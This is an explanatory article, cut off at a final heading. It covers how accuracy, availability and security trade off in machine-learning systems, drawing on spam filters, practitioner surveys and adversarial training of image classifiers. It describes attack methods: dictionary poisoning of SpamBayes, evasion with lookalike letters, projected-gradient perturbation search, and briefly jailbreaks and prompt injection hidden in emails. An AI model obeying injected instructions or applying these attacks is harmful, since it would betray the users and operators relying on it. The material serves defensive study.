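# Trade-offs between accuracy, availability and security in deployed machine-learning systems, and how they are measured

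## What accuracy, availability and security mean for a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is software in which at least one part, the model, learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, fraud detectors, face unlock on phones and chatbots are all machine-learning systems. Their operators want correct answers on ordinary inputs (accuracy), a usable response whenever a legitimate user asks for one (availability), and some resistance to people who try to abuse the system (security). These goals come from different professions. Machine-learning researchers count errors, operations engineers count failed requests and minutes of downtime, and security specialists try to break the system.

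A spam filter is a useful example because spammers have been trying to evade such filters for decades and most people have experienced the filters' mistakes. The filter scores each incoming message for how much it resembles spam and blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more real mail. The filter in the examples below is invented, as are its numbers unless a source is named.

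### Accuracy when attacks are rare

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 400 of them spam. A "positive" is a message that the filter blocks and a "negative" is one that it delivers, so every message falls into one of four cells:

| | Filter blocks it | Filter delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (400) | 360 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Legitimate mail (600) | 3 false positives | 597 true negatives |

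The filter classifies 957 of 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 95.7%. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate mail that it wrongly blocks, is 3 in 600, or 0.5%. Its false negative rate, the share of spam that it lets through, is 40 in 400, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, which matters below.

SpamBayes, a spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in a 2008 experiment, can label mail "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. They counted legitimate mail labeled "unsure" as nearly as bad for the user as a false positive, because a filter that labels everything "unsure" saves the user no time.

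If the same filter, with the same two error rates, protects a service where only 10 in 1,000,000 requests are attacks, it catches 9 attacks, misses 1 and wrongly blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. Its accuracy rises to 99.5%, but a filter that blocks nothing makes only 10 mistakes and is 99.999% accurate. Ranking the two by accuracy therefore favours the filter that blocks nothing. To match its accuracy while still missing one attack, the working filter could wrongly block only nine legitimate requests per million, a false positive rate of about 1 in 111,000.

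The algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks. Then

accuracy = *b* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false positive rate).

When *b* is 0.00001, the first term, which covers everything the filter does about attacks, adds at most a thousandth of a percentage point to accuracy. Accuracy therefore almost entirely measures how well the filter handles legitimate users.

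The base rate also changes how often a block is correct. In the mailbox, 360 of the 363 blocked messages were spam. In the rare-attack stream, 9 of the roughly 5,009 requests blocked by the same filter are attacks, fewer than 1 in 500. A reader therefore learns very little from a security filter's accuracy without also knowing its two error rates and the base rate.

Security data often looks like the second case. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes datasets with dozens of attacks among thousands of normal examples, and gives two more reasons why measured accuracy can mislead. First, deciding which examples were really attacks takes expertise and time, and the labels that antivirus products give a new threat may take 20 or 30 days to settle. Second, researchers tend to shuffle old and new samples together before splitting them into training and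 test sets. The model then trains on threats from the same period as those in the test, which no deployed filter can do, so its measured accuracy is too high.

### Availability and the error budget

Operations engineers often define availability as the fraction of well-formed requests that succeed, as Google's *Service Level Objectives* does. They express it in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.999% is five. A service-level objective is a numerical target for such a measurement, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding.

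The error budget is 100% minus the availability target. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in that period. A 99% target allows 7.2 hours, and a 99.99% target allows a little over four minutes. A percentage can look respectable and still allow long outages. The availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) lists 36.5 days of downtime a year for a 90% service.

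The same arithmetic applies to requests. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. One outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of this error budget. Google advises against a target of 100%, partly because each extra nine costs more and helps customers less, and partly because changes to a service are the main cause of outages. A team with no error budget could therefore never ship a feature or a security patch.

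Measured availability depends on which responses count as failures. In its worked example of a phone game's server, Google counts a response as a failure only if its status code is in the 500s, the range servers use to report their own faults. But when a filter blocks a customer, the server commonly returns a code in the 400s, such as "forbidden", so a wrongly blocked request is counted as a success.

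The service is unavailable to a customer whose request is wrongly blocked. If all 3 million requests in Google's example were legitimate, the hypothetical filter's 0.5% false positive rate would block 15,000 of them, five times the error budget, even with every server working normally. An operator who promises legitimate users 99.9% availability therefore needs a false positive rate below 0.1%, and lower still if the error budget must also cover ordinary breakdowns.

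Microsoft's mail services have wrongly quarantined or rejected legitimate mail in at least two incidents. According to Microsoft's customer alert *EX1227432* (2026), an updated rule meant to catch more sophisticated phishing links began to quarantine legitimate mail in Exchange Online on 5 February 2026, and the company closed the incident on 12 February. On another occasion, a mistake in spam-enforcement rules made Outlook.com reject real messages. Windows Central's *Missing emails in Outlook?* pointed out that rejection is worse for the recipient than an overactive junk folder, since nobody can search a folder for mail that never arrived. The sender might get a bounce notice.

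Failures are harder to classify when a service keeps running but its checks fail. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Mail still arrived, and affected users saw a banner saying that Gmail had not scanned the message. If a delivered message counts as a success, Gmail was largely available. If only a scanned message counts, an affected user lost up to 293 minutes of availability, nearly seven times what a 99.9% objective allows in 30 days. Some mail was also delayed. Google (2026) reported delays of ten minutes or less after the recovery, whereas Franco (2026), in *It's not you*, relayed users' reports of longer delays, with one-time login codes expiring before they could be entered.

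Operators have to decide in advance what happens when a filter breaks, and accuracy figures don't reflect that choice. The filter can fail open, letting everything through, which keeps the service available but suspends the protection, or fail closed, holding everything back, which maintains the protection but makes the service unavailable.

### Security and the threat model

Computer security specialists usually divide their subject into confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can change the data or what the system does with it) and availability. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* applies this division to machine learning. It notes that an attacker can make a service unavailable in practice without shutting it down, for example by making a content filter flag almost everything or almost nothing. Nelson and colleagues had already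 made this connection for spam filters, classing attacks that produce false negatives as violations of integrity and attacks that produce false positives as violations of availability.

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see, change and spend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs. White-box attackers may be unrealistic, but testing against them shows how badly a system could fail. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge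 of the particular defence they face, are related to white-box attacks.

The SpamBayes experiment had an unusually explicit threat model. The attacker could write any message body but could not control the headers, and the filter's owner would always correctly label the attack messages as spam before retraining the filter on them. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, so the filter learned, even from correct labels, to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, it misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. Counting messages slightly understates the scale of the attack, because these were so long that at 2% of the mailbox they contained several times as many words as all the real mail together. A user who responds by switching the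 filter off receives all the spam, so an attack on availability can also remove the filter's protection.

A narrower attack in the same experiment targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably contain. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages. The researchers also tested a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter's performance and discards those that reduce it. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message and no legitimate ones, but it could not detect the narrower attack, whose damage appears only when the targeted message arrives.

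Poisoning of this kind is one of several attacks that matter for deployed systems:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a person still reads it the same way but the model gives a different answer, for instance by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet.
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or changes examples in the training data, as with the dictionary messages.
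- In theft of data or models, the attacker questions a model and works out from its answers what its training data contained, or enough about the model to copy it.
- In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot produces something its safeguards forbid, such as the text of a phishing message.
- In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email that tells a mail assistant to forward the user's correspondence.
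- In an overload attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or such expensive ones, that legitimate users wait or get nothing.

Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. A stranger's email therefore reaches the model in the same form as the owner's instructions.

### Averages and worst cases

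Accuracy and uptime are averages over what actually happens, while security concerns the worst that can happen when an opponent chooses the inputs. For a model *f* and a message *x* whose correct label is *y*, accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y* when *x* comes from ordinary mail. Robust accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* that the threat model permits. Because the threat model also permits leaving the message unchanged, robust accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy and may be far lower.

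How far accuracy falls depends on the attack. Lowd and Meek tested "good word" attacks, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, against two kinds of statistical filter. Even without feedback from the filters, the attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either one. If the invented filter were equally vulnerable, 180 of the 360 spam messages it blocked would reach the inbox. Its false negative rate would rise from 10% to 55% and its accuracy would fall from 95.7% to 77.7%, although the filter was unchanged and its uptime was perfect.

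Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 22 give about 90%. Real attempts are seldom independent, which is often worse for the defender, because a spammer who finds one wording that works can send it to everyone. *Security and Privacy* calls it a fundamental asymmetry that developers must defend against all possible attacks while an attacker needs only one weakness. Attacks also change quickly. Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure that 68% of the phishing mail Gmail blocks differs from one day to the next, so a test on last month's attacks is partly a test on attacks that nobody sends any more.

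It seems sensible to read "worst case" as the worst that an attacker *within the threat model* can do, which makes it very important to get the threat model right. A defender who prepares for an omniscient opponent may sacrifice a lot for protection against an attacker who never appears. *Security and Privacy* observes that nearly all the sophisticated evasion attacks in the news came from academics showing what was feasible, while actual spammers mostly worked by trial and error, misspelling some words and inserting others. Simple evasion, however, is routine. Google (2023) lists lookalike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing among the tricks used against its own classifiers.

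Availability and security also rest on different kinds of evidence. Last month's uptime is calculated from what happened. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated test that reach the attacker's goal, covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try, and a cleverer attacker may do better. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks that their inventors had not foreseen. They recommend that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it, but concede that this is difficult and slow, which helps explain why teams under pressure neglect it.

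### The trade-off frontier

Once an operator has measured all three properties, they can compare designs, such as these three invented versions of the filter. For each, 40% of the incoming mail is spam and the servers never fail, so legitimate mail goes missing only when the filter wrongly blocks it. The last column comes from one fixed test in which an attacker disguises spam.

| Design | Accuracy on ordinary mail | Legitimate mail delivered | Attack success rate |
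|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95.97% | 99.95% | 50% |
| Strict | 98.10% | 99.50% | 20% |
| Clumsy | 97.24% | 99.40% | 30% |

Choosing between Lenient and Strict involves a trade-off. Strict is more accurate and much harder to fool, but it loses ten times as much real mail and would miss a 99.9% availability objective. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a lost message is compared with a successful attack. Strict is better than Clumsy in every column, so Clumsy is the wrong choice however lost mail is weighed against attacks. The trade-off frontier is the set of designs for which no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. Of these three, only Lenient and Strict are on it.

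A team that has built Lenient and Clumsy but never thought of Strict could mistake Clumsy's bad design for a trade-off. It would see the attack success rate fall from 50% to 30% while the loss of real mail rises twelvefold, and conclude that better security requires that loss. Any claim about how much accuracy or availability must be given up for security applies only to the designs that were tried.

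Google replaced the component of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers for the model. The new component, RETVec, handles deliberate misspellings better and allows a smaller model. Google reported that the spam detection rate improved by 38%, the false positive rate fell by 19.4% and use of its specialised machine-learning chips fell by 83%. The new design was better on every reported measure, so the old one had not been on the frontier. These are relative changes, and Google did not give the underlying rates or say how well the filter works against a spammer who designs messages specifically to defeat RETVec. The new filter may also be worse on some measure that the announcement left out.

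Organisations will not always find a better design. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that those optimised to withstand attack may lose accuracy. They call the trade-off frontier a Pareto front, a term from economics, and say that in most cases no point on it is mathematically best, so organisations have to decide what to give up. They advise measuring all the properties of a new defence together and plotting the results against those of rival defences. This takes more work than testing one property at a time, and the result can be inconclusive, because Vassilev and colleagues would not call a defence an improvement if it gains on one property and loses on another.

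## Why teams put accuracy and uptime first: interviews, incentives and an experiment

Testing a model against attacks takes time and money. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build machine-learning systems for companies to find out why so few of them protect those systems. Nearly half did not know that attacks on machine-learning models existed as a topic, and only one had put a defence in place.

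### What 21 practitioners said

The researchers advertised the interview as a paid job on Upwork, a freelancing site, at $89 for 90 minutes. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, because that might have drawn more replies from people who already cared about security. The participants had between one and 14 years of experience and worked on projects such as property valuation, speech recognition and military intelligence. Interviewers asked about training and current projects first and left security until later, to see whether anyone would raise it unprompted. Two researchers then independently labelled the themes in each transcript. The study's researchers were looking for obstacles and did not try to estimate how common each one is. Freelancers aged 23 to 37 may differ from the staff of a large bank or AI company, so the counts here describe only these 21 people.

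One obstacle was that participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which rarely included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Only one participant, who worked in defence, recalled an assigned task that explicitly involved such attacks, and that team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real. Three had come across the subject at university. Each could describe at least one attack, but none could describe a defence in any detail. Another participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

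The participants also had no way to judge their risk of attack. All of them tested their models, but the tests measured accuracy and related statistics. One participant asked teammates to try any input they liked and promised "a treat if you can break the model". This is a reasonable way to find bugs, but teammates tend to try odd formats and very large numbers, and are unlikely to find the calculated changes that an attacker's software would search for. Only one participant had tested a model for attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. Some would have noticed an attack if performance fell sharply or a client complained, but only after the damage was done.

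Two of the participants who felt safe were mistaken about what an attacker needs. Sending inputs to a model and looking at its outputs can be enough for an evasion attack. One participant, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers. The other, who worked in banking, relied on the security team to keep intruders out, but a client who is allowed to query a model may be able to extract its training data.

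Company goals were the remaining obstacle, and participants cited deadlines, money and accuracy. One said of projects with short deadlines, "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. A participant who built financial models said the bank would not accept this, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse, so resistance to these defences depends partly on how serious people think the threat is.

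It was often unclear who was responsible for security. Different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. The banking participant had never worked on a project with the company's security team. A few people did more than their job required, including one who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do. Others said they followed the rules they were given, which did not cover attacks on models.

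### Larger samples and newer studies

Like these freelancers, many organisations neglected the problem. For an earlier Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, speaking at each to whoever built the models and whoever was responsible for security. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which does not match its table.) The sample probably overstates how much attention companies in general pay to the subject, since 22 of the 28 organisations were in fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity.

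Kumar and colleagues also found that many security analysts assumed the popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack. One organisation that rented its models from a cloud provider expected the provider to make them robust. Several of the freelancers said they would look for ready-made protection in a library or cloud platform, though none knew of any. Nobody may build a defence if the people using a tool and the people guarding the network both believe its supplier has dealt with the problem.

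Studies from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same priorities, though with less evidence. For *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025) interviewed six people at four Swedish companies that supply AI systems to other businesses. All four companies named reliability, efficient use of resources and "functional suitability", which means doing what the client asked for, among their main priorities. One company explained reliability partly as availability. None named security as a main priority, but the researchers had chosen companies with established processes for qualities such as reliability and accuracy, so the interviews don't show that these companies ignored security altogether.

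Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and concluded that developers still treat security as minor compared with functionality. That conclusion rests on earlier surveys. In one, by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and wrote that the gap between AI adoption and readiness to secure it is still widening. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which the paper discloses. None of the three studies repeated the earlier interviews, so they cannot show whether more teams now test their models against attack than in 2020 or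 2023.

### Rewards when one task is hard to measure

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of neglect. In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the test does not cover.

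The simplest version has a single task. A worker puts in effort *t*, which is worth *t* to the employer. The employer cannot see *t*, only a measurement equal to *t* plus random noise with variance σ². Pay is a fixed salary plus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes the effort as much as losing ½*ct*² in pay, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The worker also dislikes unpredictable pay, as much as losing ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the worker's risk aversion.

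The best reward follows in three steps:

1. The worker keeps adding effort until the reward for one more unit, α, equals its cost, *ct*. Effort is therefore α/*c*.
2. The employer and worker together gain the value of the effort minus its cost and the cost of the risk, which is α/*c* − α²/(2*c*) − ½*r*α²σ².
3. This gain is largest where its derivative with respect to α is zero: 1/*c* − α/*c* − *r*ασ² = 0.

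Rearranging the last line gives

α = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·σ²).

With perfect measurement, α is 1 and the worker receives the full value of any extra effort. Suppose *r* and *c* are both 1, and take two invented noise variances: 0.25 for measuring accuracy work with a large test set, and 9 for measuring security work by counting break-ins. The best reward is then 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for security, so the worker puts eight times as much effort into accuracy, although the employer values the two equally. This imbalance is reasonable, because a large bonus for something measured so badly would mostly reward luck.

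So far, work on accuracy has not made work on security any harder. In practice they compete for the same hours. Let *k* be the degree to which they compete, from 0 if they do not compete at all to 1 if an hour spent on one is simply an hour lost to the other. Suppose also that the employer cannot measure security at all and so cannot reward it, but that engineers will do some of it anyway because they think it matters. Keeping the other numbers as before, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula becomes

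α = (1 − *k*)/(1 + 0.25(1 − *k*²)),

where α is now the best reward for accuracy.

| Competition for hours (*k*) | Best reward for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 |

Accuracy is equally easy to measure in the first and last rows. The best reward for it falls because more and more of the effort it attracts is taken from security work. When *k* is 1, even a tiny reward makes an hour of accuracy work more attractive than an hour of security work, so the engineer stops doing security work. On a flat salary, the engineer has no reason to prefer either and will divide the time as the employer asks.

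The zero in the last row is based on the assumption that the employer wants some of both accuracy and security. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat salary is best when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Security is seldom that essential, because an undefended model can be very useful as long as nobody attacks it. An employer who puts a low value on security may do better to give up on it and reward accuracy in full.

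Mink and colleagues did not study how their participants were paid, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits the interviews only by analogy, with deadlines and clients' demands in place of the bonus. It suggests that employers should measure security better, and that they should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A separate security team seems to divide the work this way, but several of the freelancers had no contact with theirs. Machine-learning work is also hard to divide. An attacker can plant bad examples while one team collects the data, but the team able to defend against them may be the one that later trains the model, and the harm appears only once the model is in use.

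### Whether observation can show that a system is secure

Measurement may be harder to improve than the model implies. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that a break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Even a year without a break-in is not proof, because the attack may come the next year.

A single successful attack can refute the claim that a defence is sufficient. Refuting the claim that a defence is necessary would take a system that is secure without it, and no one can ever observe that a system is secure. Anyone deciding which defences to buy therefore faces a list of necessary ones that new attacks can lengthen but no observation can shorten. Herley gives the example of using a different password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. If this is treated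 as necessary, a person with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords has to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Yet Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident.

The more modest claim that a defence *improves* security is not much easier to test. If people with and without the defence fare equally well, it may be because the attack it protects against has not happened yet, or because attackers have found an easier way in for now. When attacks are rare, a trial also needs an enormous sample. If one user in a million falls victim each year and a defence halves that rate, a trial would have to follow nearly 50 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

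Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because one can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), claims about machine-learning defences made without a threat model are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An example of a complete claim, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), is 90% accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the model and may change each number in the input by at most 0.031. Anyone who gets accuracy below 90% within those limits has refuted the claim.

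*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) argues that refutability is a simplistic test of whether research is scientific, and that philosophers of science have largely moved beyond it. The paper considers it more useful to ask how to make reliable observations and when they justify a conclusion. That seems right as a defence of security research, but it is less helpful to a manager who has a deadline for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and who would probably prefer a numerical claim about a specified attacker.

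Part of Herley's argument still applies to such a claim. A test can show that a model fails against a particular attacker, but not that this attacker will ever appear, so the manager learns how well the defence works but still has to guess whether the company needs it.

### An experiment with bonus points

A repeatable test at least gives an employer something to reward. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such rewards in a software engineering course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Over one semester, 84 students in 14 teams wrote multiplayer Android games, so the experiment concerns ordinary software, not machine learning. The reward was marks rather than money. Each student could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of 200 ordinary points, and the bonus was enough to raise the final mark by a full grade.

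Six teams could earn the bonus by improving the general quality of their code. The other eight could earn it by reducing the number of warnings that three automatic security scanners gave per line of code. If a team halved this figure from one project stage to the next, each member received five of the ten points available for that stage. A team whose figure rose lost nothing. Both groups saw the quality reports and the security reports, and their written instructions differed by one phrase. The students did not know they were part of an experiment.

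The teams rewarded for security had a median of 0.05 warnings per line, against 0.08 for the others. The difference was statistically significant in the simplest analysis (*p* = 0.034), but not in one that accounted for project stage and whether the code ran on the phone or on the server (*p* = 0.28).

The timing is a bigger problem, because no bonus was available for the first stage, yet by the end of it the security group's server code already had about a third as many warnings as the other group's. The gap in warnings per line did not widen significantly in the two stages that carried a bonus. Students had heard about the bonus at the start and may have been careful from the beginning, although a bonus for *improvement* gives a team some reason to begin badly. The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the bonus. One instructor taught only the comparison group and two taught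 only the security group, whose teams were larger on average.

Rass and colleagues cite one more result in favour of the bonus, although the figures suggest the opposite. They divided each team's warnings per line by its figure from the previous stage, so by their own definition a ratio above 1 means that the code got worse. For server code, the ratio averaged 4.91 in the security group and 2.73 in the other. These averages may not mean much, because the difference was not significant and the ratio can become huge when a team starts with almost no warnings.

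Even a clear fall in warnings would not have shown that the games were harder to attack, because scanners raise false alarms and miss real weaknesses, some of the warnings concerned code quality more than security, and nobody tried to break into the finished games. The researchers also acknowledge that a team could plant problems early and collect points for removing them later, though they saw no obvious sign of this. The experiment shows that a scoring system of this kind is practical to run, but it is weak evidence that rewards make software more secure.

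### The case for spending little on security

Teams may be right to neglect attacks on their models. As an invented example, suppose a company faces a 4% chance each year of an attack that would cost $2 million, and a defence would halve that chance. The defence would save an average of $40,000 a year, far less than the millions it would cost each year to employ the team of specialists that the defence contractor described. A security analyst interviewed by Kumar and colleagues made a similar point, saying that the organisation's main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

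The best available figures on how often machine-learning systems are attacked come from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow. Of these, six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. Only five, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning itself. Two of those five reported image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the clearer cases, workers hired to label training data, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

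Many respondents had good reasons not to worry. Some trained their models only on data that no outsider could touch, such as results from their own clinical studies. Organisations that had already experienced a circumvention, or thought one likely, had more protective measures. They may have spent more on protection because they faced more risk, or organisations that take security seriously may notice more attacks.

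That ambiguity matters because people rarely notice attacks they do not look for. None of the freelancers monitored their models for attacks, so their saying they had never had one would have been weak evidence. Mink and colleagues list attacks that did come to light, including one in which attackers fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. They suspect that many others go unreported. The survey is also from 2022, before chatbots and AI agents let large numbers of strangers send text to a company's model, so its figures may be far too low for such systems.

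For neglect to be rational, somebody must also have weighed the risk. A company that assessed its exposure and decided to spend the money on defending against phishing may well have chosen correctly. But most of the freelancers said they had not tested their models, and some misunderstood what an attacker would need. If they were spending the right amount on security, it was by luck.

A company can also calculate its own costs and benefits correctly and still spend too little on security from everyone else's point of view. If nine tenths of the damage from an attack fell on customers, the defence that saves $40,000 a year would save the company itself only $4,000. At a price of $20,000 a year, it would be worth buying for the company and its customers taken together, but not for the company alone. Leaks of training data are a likely example, since the people described in the data suffer much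 of the harm. Rass and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which companies have little reason to invest in security unless customers will pay more for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom, citing the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz, mention a similar problem with fire insurance. Insured homeowners spend too little on preventing fires because the insurer bears much of the loss, so there is a case for subsidising fire extinguishers. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend public investment in AI security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of that money would presumably go to security firms like those that employ several of them, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Better information about attacks would help a company that has underestimated its own losses, but would not give it a reason to pay for losses that fall on other people.

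## Image classifiers: accuracy on ordinary and on attacked inputs

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have used these models for years to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, partly because the attack is easy to define. The attacker changes a picture's pixel values by amounts too small to mislead a person, and succeeds if the model then classifies the picture wrongly.

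The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most ε, normally 8. (Divided by 255, this is the 0.031 in the claim quoted earlier from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.) RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes one undefended model for comparison. That model classifies 94.78% of the ordinary test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

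### Searching for the worst change

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after every change within the limit. With up to 17 possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, nobody can try them all, so testers search for a harmful change instead. The standard search, projected gradient descent, relies on the model's loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse:

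1. Start from the image plus a small random change.
2. Calculate, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value, and return to step 2.

An attack may fail to find an input that the model misclassifies because the model is robust or because the search is poor. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack could lower the measured figure.

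Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. For each batch of training images, the software finds harmful changes and then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* so that the model does better on the changed images. As a formula, training looks for

min over *θ* of the average, over training images, of [max over |*δ*| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)],

where *L* is the loss on an image *x* with correct label *y*, and |*δ*| is the largest change to any single number. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside them is the defence. Because a change that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones, the software has to repeat the search after every adjustment. A ten-step search makes each training step about nine times as expensive as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits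 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

### A dataset where the trade-off is unavoidable

Adversarial training can also raise or lower accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it improved accuracy on handwritten digits when training examples were scarce, probably because the altered images served as extra training examples. The benefit faded as they added data, and with full datasets the adversarially trained models were less accurate than normally trained ones. To explain the loss, they constructed an artificial dataset in which no amount of training data can prevent it.

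Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the class with probability *p* (here 0.95), and many weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred a small distance η from zero on the side of the correct class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, for illustration, one weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out, so a classifier that uses this average is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs.

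Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class puts its centre 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can get the best of both. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is *e*, then

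robust accuracy ≤ *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy has at most 95% robust accuracy. This limit falls to 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy and to 19% at 99%.

The 19% comes from limits on how often the classifier can follow the strong feature when the weak ones contradict it. In 5% of ordinary cases the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones, taken together, are right. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. After the attack, the weak features also contradict the strong one in the 95% of cases where the strong one is right. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the earlier ones, so it follows the strong feature, now correctly, in at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all inputs.

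Real photographs don't have one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits, and found that the normally trained classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the answer, while the robust one ignored them. They also considered the objection that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly. They replied that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit fragile patterns that people are insensitive to. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of a real model's accuracy comes from such patterns.

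### TRADES and the price of each extra point

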